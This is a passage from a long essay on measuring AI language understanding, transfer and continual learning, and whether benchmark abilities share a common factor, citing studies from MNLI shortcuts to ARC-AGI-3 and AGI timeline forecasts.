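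GPT-3's score of 88.3% in 2020 is harder to dismiss, because the model had no special training on schemas. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in its training text, but the score was only 2.6% lower on sentences without such overlap. Hofstadter was therefore right that machines would pass the test without settling the question of understanding, but he was wrong about how they would do it. They passed through general pretraining, which also improved translation, summarising and much else.

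A program that fails the challenge lacks human common sense, but passing is only weak evidence that a program has it, since some of the systems that passed in 2019 could do little besides choose between two nouns. Kocijan and colleagues also point out that the schemas leave out large areas of common sense. For example, only one schema involves reasoning about what someone believes about another person's beliefs.

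### Right answers by the wrong route

Inference tests show more clearly how a model can score well for the wrong reasons. In MNLI, the largest one in GLUE, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Online workers wrote the second sentences, and their wording could hint at the answer. For example, they often wrote a contradiction by adding "not" or "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that a simple classifier which saw only the second sentence was right 53% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

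Wang's team ran a similar check on their diagnostic set, for which experts had written the sentence pairs. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance, so low scores on this set by models that saw both sentences are better evidence of what those models could not do.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for another shortcut, which is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if the first contains all its words. This rule works about nine times out of ten in MNLI's training data, but it fails on some pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT answered 84% of ordinary MNLI questions correctly. When the first sentence contained every word of the second, however, it usually answered that the second followed, so it did far worse than guessing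 on pairs where the second did not follow.

Adding similar examples to the training data corrected much of this, but a follow-up study showed that an ordinary test can miss the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same BERT model 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Ordinary tests had also missed the shortcuts used by the Pong agents and the image networks that relied on texture.

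### Recombining familiar parts

*DeBERTa* says that people have compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts, but the model lacks it. A person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "dax and then sing".

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks for this in 2018 with an artificial language called SCAN. A network had to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into a sequence of actions. When they chose the training commands at random, the network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. They then trained it on "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of the other verbs. It got at most 1.2% of new commands such as "jump twice" right. Its training had included "twice" with every other verb, but it had not learned that the word applies to any verb.

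Lake and Baroni reported a very different result in *Nature* in 2023. They showed 25 people a few nonsense words with the coloured circles each word produced. "Dax" might mean a red circle, while "fep" meant repeating the previous word's circle three times. People then had to work out new combinations, such as "dax fep", and got about 81% right. A network did about as well and made some of the same kinds of mistake.

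The network had trained on a long series of such puzzles, with new meanings for the words in each. Memorising what "dax" meant in one puzzle didn't help in the next, so the network had to learn to infer meanings from each puzzle's examples and combine them. Training on varied levels improved the CoinRun agents for a similar reason.

This result refutes the view that ordinary neural networks can't recombine parts systematically. It is weaker evidence that they will do so when trained for something else. The languages had very few words, and the network still failed on SCAN when the correct sequence was longer than any it had seen in training. The network also learned to recombine words from puzzles that people had designed to teach that skill, whereas a child learns it while learning to talk.

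### Whether text alone can give meaning

The failures so far are all on tests, so better systems might overcome them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller presented a deeper objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). By "form" they mean the words and marks of a language, and by "meaning" the relation between these and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve. A language model trains only on form, so its data contain only one side of this relation. Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn meaning from such data, however much text it trains on.

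They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, A and B, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting B's replies that it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can still reply convincingly with general praise. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

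The story combines a claim about what happens inside the octopus with a prediction about what it will fail to do. Only the prediction can be tested, and the evidence so far is against it. Chatbots give sensible answers when someone describes a bear and a few sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that the internet contains plenty of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only one pair of correspondents to learn from. That is true, but it makes the limit depend on the amount and variety of text, and their argument was meant to hold for any amount.

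One reply is that text contains some information about the world. People mention neighbouring towns together and describe journeys between them, so a model that predicts text well can learn some geography. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple calculation could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from numbers inside Llama 2, a language model from Meta. This is evidence against the idea that form contains nothing about the world. But a map of how places relate to one another may be useless to someone who can't tell where she is on it. Finding coordinates in a model also does not prove that the model uses them.

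Another reply to that last problem comes from a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the network produced moves that fit the new position. It was therefore using a representation of the board that it had built from form alone.

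Othello is a small world in which every detail affects the legal moves. In a messier case, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always gave valid turns, but its answers implied a street map with streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%. A network can thus build a partial model of the world that works until something unusual happens.

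A third reply is that many models now train on images, sound and robot movements as well as text. Bender and Koller accept that such training is outside their argument. If the lack of it had been limiting language understanding, adding pictures should have clearly improved results on language tests. In 2021, Tian Yun and colleagues compared models trained with and without pictures, and found no significant advantage for the picture-trained ones on text tasks, including physical common sense. These models were small by today's standards, but the large gains on language tests came mostly from more text and better training, so the missing connection to the world was not the main obstacle to those gains.

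The testable part of Bender and Koller's argument is therefore now a weaker claim, that models trained on text will be least reliable about the things that text describes poorly.

### Where language is still hard

After SuperGLUE, the best-known tests moved from short passages to expert knowledge. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, close to the estimated 89.8% for experts. One check found mistakes in about 6.5% of the questions, so MMLU can no longer separate the best models. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of postgraduate science questions. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 37.5% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from specialists. The best models had scored below 10% on that exam at the start of the year. Stronger models have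 come out since, so the best scores in late 2026 are at least this high.

Language models' high exam scores should be discounted somewhat. Roitblat points out that 20 hours of practice raises a student's score on the SAT, a US college entrance test, by about 115 points, and that language models have had far more practice material than any student. The change in test content is still informative. Test designers have largely stopped looking for short English passages that an ordinary reader understands and the best models don't. A person who fails Humanity's Last Exam, for example, can often follow the English but usually lacks the specialist knowledge.

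The claim that a machine must have general intelligence before it can handle ordinary language was therefore wrong. Language models summarise, translate and answer questions well, yet still miscount objects that a child could count. The hope that language ability would bring all other abilities with it was wrong for the same reason. A weaker claim still holds: models understand language much less reliably when the text is long, the meaning is indirect or the language has few written records.

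Language models have more trouble finding information in a long text when the question shares few words with the relevant sentence. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues hid one such sentence in a long passage. A model might have to work out who had been to Dresden from a remark that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, with no mention of the city's name. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly with short passages and 69.7% with about 32,000 tokens, the length of a short book. Most of the other models lost more than half their score at that length, although their makers advertised support for at least four times as much text. Newer models probably do better, but the experiment shows that a model can accept a long document without being able to use all of it.

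Indirect meaning belongs to pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond their literal words. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari et al., 2025) altered puns to remove their double meaning, for example by replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" in "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke." Models often still found a double meaning, apparently because the sentence still sounded like the start of a joke. GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when it misread "cirto" in a comic.

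The gap between languages is easier to measure. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), which puts the same difficult questions in many languages, reports scores up to 24.3 points lower in languages with little text online than in widely used ones. The questions require the same knowledge in every language, so the difference comes from the language itself. Longpre and colleagues found that most pairs of languages interfere with each other in training, which suggests that adding more English text will not close this gap by itself.

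The internet contains almost no text in Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in Indonesia. In 2023 researchers put a Kalamang grammar book into the prompt, and language models began to translate the language. A 2025 study by Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that nearly all the improvement came from the examples. The models gained almost nothing from the grammatical explanations, which a linguist might use to learn the language.

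## Learning new tasks after training: what remains of the transfer gap

A language model with a Kalamang grammar book in its prompt can translate some Kalamang. It loses this ability when the conversation ends, because its weights never changed. A linguist who worked through the same book would still know some of it a month later, and would probably find a related language easier to learn. Today, people who say machines can't transfer what they learn usually mean something like this difference.

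### From transfer to continual learning

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind and head of Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known person to have called transfer the missing piece. In an undated clip, transcribed under the title *Demis Hassabis*, he calls it "the key to actually general intelligence". He says he has played so many board games that he can bring useful rules of thumb to any new one, and that no machine can do this. He thought machines would first need conceptual knowledge, meaning ideas that no longer depend on the particular sights and sounds from which they were learned.

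A similar view appears in *AI and Neuroscience*, by Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017). People who can drive can usually handle an unfamiliar car, and the article describes giving machines this ability as a key challenge. It offers progressive networks as a first step. A progressive network learns one video game, freezes those weights and adds new layers for the next game. The new layers can use the output of the old ones, so learning the first game helps with the second. Freezing the old weights preserves the first skill, but the network grows with every task.

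By January 2025, Hassabis was listing reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing from AI systems. A year later at Davos, he told Kantrowitz that general AI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, and suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term planning (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*). In February 2026, he told an audience in India that current systems were not good at creativity, continued learning or long-term planning (IISc, *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He said they were also inconsistent, because a model that can win a gold medal at the Maths Olympiad may still fail a fairly simple problem if it is worded a certain way.

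Transfer is no longer a separate item on these lists, presumably because pretrained models do a good deal of it. It is now included in continual learning. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that "general" means able to learn new knowledge in any domain.

His forecasts have changed more than his list. In January 2025 he said general AI was three to five years away, and at Davos he said five to ten. In a Stanford conversation published in June (McDowell, 2026), he said about 2030, give or take a year. These dates probably don't come from the list, because nobody knows how long a breakthrough takes.

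Hassabis has also proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it comes up with general relativity. This resembles the talkie experiment but is far more demanding. Almost no physicist of the time would have passed, so a machine could fail and still be able to learn most jobs.

### Three forecasters and a video game

In 2023, Habryka's *AI Timelines* brought together three forecasters who disagreed about how much transfer matters. They were Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. Each gave a median estimate of how long it would be before AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40.

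Cotra thought that language models learned new things badly. When GPT-3 translated a sentence after seeing a few examples, it had already learned English and French in pretraining, and learned from the examples only that the task was to translate between them. She contrasted this with humans, whose ancestors evolved to hunt on the savannah and who now build rockets and run companies with the same kind of brain. In her view, language models had nothing like this "savannah-to-boardroom generalization".

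She did not think models needed to learn new tasks quickly to change the world. A grizzly bear is good at catching salmon because evolution gave it the instincts, and pretraining could make a model good at programming in a similar way. Such a model could transform AI research even if it were slow to learn anything very different. She expected this weakness to leave many awkward gaps, which would take bigger models or a lot of tedious engineering to fill. This was one reason her timeline was longer than Kokotajlo's. He agreed about the weakness but thought engineers could work around it quickly.

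Erdil gave the weakness more weight. He expected the systems of the early 2030s to be very good at some things and to fail bizarrely at others, which would stop them from replacing people throughout the economy. Another participant asked whether he would change his mind if a model trained on platform games, point-and-click adventures and visual novels was given a first-person shooter for the first time in 2025 and played it decently after about an hour. Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards the other side.

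Habryka writes in the introduction that better transfer of this kind would have shortened all three estimates. According to the more careful closing summary, which all three forecasters approved, such transfer would have moved Erdil's estimate towards Cotra's and Cotra's towards Kokotajlo's, but Kokotajlo did not consider extreme transfer decisive for his own forecast.

They also gave probabilities for general AI by 2027 at successive stages of a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote.

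| What has happened so far | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A model works in the background as a general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A larger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Constant training on customers' tasks keeps adding skills | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does nearly all the research at a leading laboratory | 95% | 87% | 95% |

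The stage with the games implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for Cotra and 1.3 for each of the others. Erdil's small change looks odd after what he had said about the shooter. But the scenario doesn't specify which games the model had practised, and one participant assumed that they were mostly similar to the new ones. In that case, playing the new games well would show little transfer.

The forecasters looked back on the conversation around the start of 2025. Cotra had shortened her estimate substantially. She had expected models to take two or three years to saturate a set of new benchmarks, whose tasks take experts up to a few hours, but they seemed likely to do it in half that time. She had also expected an assistant that could book flights and shop well enough for her to use it, but none had appeared. If one had, in addition to the fast progress on benchmarks, she would have agreed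 with Kokotajlo, whose median was still 2027. Erdil said that progress in mathematics and revenue had been two or three times as fast as he expected. He did not shorten his forecast by the same factor, because models' progress in staying coherent over long tasks was roughly on trend.

None of the three gave better transfer as a reason for the change. Cotra's revision is what we would expect from her own argument, since models had become more useful at programming without learning new things the way people do.

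### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, put learning at the centre of a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A high score at one task shows little by itself, he argued, because developers can buy it with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into new skills. In simplified form,

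intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how much the task requires beyond what the system has practised. Prior knowledge counts only as far as it helps with that task.

Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 at a game with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 1 unit of prior knowledge. One needs 1 unit of practice, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (1 + 1) = 0.2. The other needs 9 units and scores 0.04. DQN, which practised each Atari game for hundreds of hours, would do badly on this measure even at the games where it beat people.

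Nobody can calculate Chollet's score for a real system, because it depends on the length of the shortest computer programs that would solve the task, and no general procedure can find those. As a practical substitute, he published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to keep only the largest shape or to complete a symmetrical pattern. The puzzles rely on ideas that young children have, such as objects and counting, so that people and machines start with similar knowledge. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers shouldn't help much.

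The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions.

| Version | Task | Early scores of language models | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | 0% (GPT-3, 2020), 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (o3 preview, December 2024), 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with more complicated rules | Below 5% | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
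| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Work out an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

OpenAI's o3 was the first language model to do well on ARC-AGI-1. It reasoned at length before it answered, and its score rose to 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Its weights stayed fixed while it solved the puzzles, so the result is strong evidence that a fixed network can handle a rule it has never seen. It is weaker evidence of efficient learning, because OpenAI had trained the model on some of the public practice puzzles and people need much less computation.

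Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle combines several rules, and the benchmark includes only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. In December 2025 the foundation noticed that a version of Gemini 3 used the standard ARC colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, so the model's training data probably included many ARC puzzles. Under Chollet's formula, such training counts as prior knowledge, and a high score therefore demonstrates less intelligence.

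ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the test that the forecasters discussed. The player sees a grid and a few possible actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels build on earlier ones. The score for a level falls with the square of the number of actions a system takes relative to people, so a system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%. A system that finished every level but always took three times as many actions as people would score only 11%. The 0.5% score in March is therefore compatible with some slow progress in the games, all of which people could solve.

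Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls how much of the history stays in the prompt. On the same day, the foundation reported that Astra scored 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing context.

The lower figure is the fairer comparison with 0.5%, because the standard harness treats every developer's model alike. The higher figure is better evidence of what Astra can do with good support. The 37-point difference suggests that many of Astra's remaining failures on the standard harness came from mishandling the record of what it had tried, and fewer from failing to work out the rules. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark, while the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was general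 AI.

This would probably have satisfied Erdil only in part. A system can now learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person, which no Atari agent could do. But the games are small and turn-based, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what Astra practised. Developers can study the public sample games and generate thousands like them. The agents trained on varied levels of CoinRun also did well on new levels, but that showed transfer only within one kind of game.

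Models that did well on one version of ARC-AGI did badly on the next when it appeared, which suggests that much of their skill was specific to the format. The low starting scores partly reflect selection, because the foundation designs each version to defeat current models. Selection is a weaker explanation for how long models took to recover. Language models needed about five years to pass 60% on ARC-AGI-1, less than one year on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Either models have become better at learning new kinds of puzzle, or developers have become faster at training for them. Outsiders could distinguish these explanations by testing models on each new version, using only models whose training ended before anyone had described it.

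### What a fixed model can remember

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when training ends and serve the same model to everyone. They do this because an update that helps one customer could make the model worse for another or reveal private information, and because they would have to repeat their safety tests. But it means that the model's weights don't change with experience, even after a thousand days in a job.

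A long prompt can partly make up for this. Some models accept a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. An office worker who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day would fill that in less than eight weeks. Long prompts also take a lot of computation. In the standard design, the network compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Models also use long texts less reliably than short ones, as NoLiMa showed.

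Another method is to let the model write notes, which software saves and inserts into later prompts. Cotra suggested this in 2023 as a way around poor learning. In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a "cheatsheet" that it could update between problems. On a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, its success rate rose from about 10% to 99%. The model had written a short program that solves such puzzles, saved it and reused it.

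Notes can record the whole skill in this case because it fits in one short program. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the opposite case the same year. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. However good the instructions became, no student would learn to play from them. Much of what an experienced employee knows probably falls between these two cases, so notes would convey only part of it.

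*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, treats using long prompts and searching stored documents as ways of hiding a missing ability. Three of the ten abilities it scores concern memory.

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
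| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |

Both models scored zero for storing new information beyond the current conversation, although GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics. They earned their retrieval points by producing ideas and associations fluently, and neither earned any for avoiding invented facts. The zeros for storage depend partly on the decision not to count stored notes, but a customer whose assistant remembers her preferences may not care where it keeps them. Weighting the abilities equally is also arbitrary, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory might fail at far more than a tenth of jobs.

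Even within a single prompt, current models learn less reliably than people might expect from their exam scores. In early 2026, researchers from Tencent and Fudan University introduced CL-bench, whose tasks depend on provided documents containing information that could not have been in the models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

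Each task has about 17 separate requirements, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. A model that met each requirement 90% of the time, independently, would solve about 17% of the tasks (0.9^17 ≈ 0.17). The result could therefore come from models that understand most of a new document but get a detail wrong. Such details matter in many jobs. For example, a lawyer who applies only nine-tenths of the rules correctly will still lose cases.

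### Teaching a model after release

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that having a user's data in the context window wasn't enough. Ideally, he said, experience would change the model itself over time, but the technique for this "has not been cracked yet". He pointed out that DeepMind's game programs had kept learning on top of what they already knew, but only in games, which are much easier than the real world.

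Fine-tuning, the obvious way to make a model remember new things, can also make it forget old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in 2025 by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions it could answer before. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score on the old questions by 89%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 71%. The researchers' own method reduced it by 11% while teaching the new facts equally well.

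Their model had a large bank of memory slots, and each piece of text used only a few of them. To store a new fact, the researchers updated only the slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text seldom used. Other knowledge mostly relied on different slots, so it survived. The experiment used simple facts, which are easier to keep apart than skills. Learning to negotiate, for example, might change how a person does many other things.

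Learning after training depends on the data a model is trained on as well as on which weights change. SEAL, a 2025 method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a model generate its own fine-tuning data. Given a passage, the model lists some of the passage's implications and is fine-tuned on them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for generating data that improves its later answers. Without the passage in the prompt, the model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. But when the model was fine-tuned on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell.

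In 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on worked solutions, even when both teach the new task equally well. It also changes the model less. In January 2026, Shenfeld's group used the same idea to turn in-context learning into a lasting change. One copy of the model sees a demonstration in its prompt, and a second copy learns to respond like the first without seeing the demonstration. The second copy learned several skills in sequence with little loss of the earlier ones.

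These methods make it more plausible that networks of this kind can learn continually, but they worked on models much smaller than the leading ones, and over a few tasks or thousands of facts. A year in a job involves far more, and much of the feedback is late or ambiguous. An employee may find out in June that something she did in February annoyed a client, and still learn the right lesson from it.

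### Fundamental gap or engineering problem

Some researchers think that no amount of ordinary training will close the transfer gap. They can point to how much text models need. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while a child hears and reads perhaps 100 million words by age 13. If pretraining works only because it covers nearly everything, models will be weakest at jobs that are unusual or change quickly, and general AI will need a different way of learning.

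Cotra replies to such comparisons that pretraining corresponds to evolution as well as to childhood. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the child's brain, so 100 million words are only part of its training. This is a fair point about how much training it takes to produce a learner, but it doesn't help an employer whose trained model still can't learn the job.

She and Kokotajlo answer the employer better when they argue that developers can train models directly for whatever work is valuable. What one copy learns can also reach every other copy at the next update, whereas each human apprentice has to start from scratch. On this view, developers may train models on so many tasks that few people notice the lack of transfer. AI that is good at AI research might also invent the missing way of learning.

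How quickly AI can learn many occupations depends on whether each one needs its own training. Suppose there are 800 occupations, a model needs six months of training for each, and developers can handle 20 at a time. Covering them all would take 20 years. If transfer cut the training to one month, it would take just over three years. But with enough money to handle 200 at a time, it would take only two years even at six months each. This may be why people who expect very heavy spending on AI often worry less about transfer.

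However, money can't buy every kind of training data. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that agents learn to handle unusual cases largely by doing real tasks in real organisations. A travel-booking agent has to book real trips and sometimes get them wrong, and few customers want to be test subjects. He also thought that the consequences of mistakes explained which agents were already useful. A reader can correct an error in an agent's research report, while a shopping agent may buy the wrong thing.

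Cotra asked what would happen if skills from games, programming and other simulated settings carried over to such work. Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against his view. He thought the same of an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he expected the cost to fall. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation alone would make agents reliable enough.

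Cotra worried that companies might create a flexible learner almost entirely through simulations and internal use. The public would then encounter it suddenly, after years of using much less capable products.

If the transfer gap is fundamental, agents in unfamiliar workplaces will still need data and engineering for each new role, even as scores on tests like ARC-AGI-3 keep rising. If broad training makes the gap unimportant, agents should need less data and engineering for each role, even if their weights stay fixed after training.

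An employer could test this by giving a model and a new employee the same job for six months, with no limits on the notes the model can keep. Both would probably improve in the first few weeks. If Patel is right, the model would then level off, while the employee would still be improving in the sixth month.

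## Whether abilities improve together

A six-month trial would show whether a model can learn one job, but forecasts of general AI also depend on whether models that improve at one kind of work improve at others. A breakthrough in mathematics should raise a forecast for legal work only if its cause also makes models better at legal work. In the odds calculation for HLMI, several advances counted for less as separate evidence because they shared a cause, but a shared cause also makes each advance more useful for predicting the next.

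Researchers have used a method from intelligence testing to look for shared causes. They treat AI models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, then check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

### From correlations to a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained this. The statistical counterpart of g is a common factor, a dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

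Principal component analysis is one way to find such a dimension. Its first component is a weighted sum of each test-taker's scores, with the weights chosen to spread the test-takers out as much as possible. Researchers then compare the variance of this component, a measure of its spread, with the total variance of all the tests.

Suppose many models take three tests, and the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.7. Rescaling each test to a variance of 1 makes the total variance 3. The tests are all equally related, so they get equal weights. By convention the squares of the weights add up to 1, which makes each weight 1/√3, and the variance of the weighted sum is

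(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4

The 6 is there because each of the three pairs counts twice. The first component therefore carries 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance. With correlations of 0.4 it would carry 60%. For k tests that all have the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

| Correlation between tests | Share with 3 tests | Share with 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 46% |
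| 0.7 | 80% | 73% |

A first component that explains a high percentage of the variance is less impressive when there are only a few tests, because even three unrelated tests give one that explains a third. Some researchers use factor analysis instead, which separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each. Percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

### How strong the factor is in language models

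Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50%.

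Other samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, found a median correlation of 0.79 between model rankings on benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between rankings on benchmarks in different categories. Models' rankings in programming therefore predict their rankings in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test would. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so individual correlations are unreliable.

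The factor may look stronger in models than in people partly because of the tests. Many AI benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions, and a model doesn't get tired or lose concentration, so chance has less effect on its score. On the six shortest tests in Ilić and Gignac's collection, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and scores on similar tests tend to correlate. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also treats the strong factor as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

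A strong factor describes differences between models and doesn't show that they are close to general AI. A group of weak models can have as strong a factor as a group of capable ones. If every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so the task can't affect the factor. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement (knowledge and skills acquired in training).

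### Signs of separate abilities

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They labelled these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next word of ordinary text. The three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Reasoning had a correlation of 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with language modelling.

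Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text. This suggests that the same change can help one ability and harm another. However, 29 models are very few for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the scores poorly.

The number of factors researchers find also depends on their rule for when to stop looking for more. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that Maimon and colleagues found eight factors in 60 models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and settled on one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

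In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in scores, and every benchmark has a positive weight in it. A much weaker second component separates agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from advanced mathematics and vision. It shows only what a model is relatively good at, given its general level. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. OpenAI's GPT-5 was among the five at the other end, although it was one of the strongest models overall. The second component was barely distinguishable from chance, but it matched Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic programming.

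In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that the common factor has weakened since developers began releasing reasoning models. He compared models from successive periods on four tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
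| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last row is too weak to support his argument. Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the middle row, which destroys any real relation between the tests. The first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With only four models, chance produces such a figure more easily. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then, which left little variation for a factor to explain. He accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

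Krakauer also removed the common factor from five tests and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative. He concludes that models trade one ability for another, for example knowledge for programming. But the five tests had almost equal weights, so removing the factor was much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's adjusted scores then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence of a trade-off. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with postgraduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which is more informative.

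### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Different abilities can appear to improve together across AI models because newer models tend to be better at both, even if improving one ability wouldn't improve the other. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary both rise with age among children aged 5 to 15, but wearing bigger shoes doesn't improve a child's vocabulary. One set of results in Epoch AI's comparison runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank the later model higher.

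To correct for this, researchers calculate the typical score on each test for models of a given date, then analyse only how far each model is above or below it. Kearns (2025) made a similar correction for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. He argues that the common factor in such studies mostly measures model size.

| Study | Corrected for | Measure | Before | After |
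|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component, 19 models | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the common variance, 96 model configurations | 74.5% | 59.6% |
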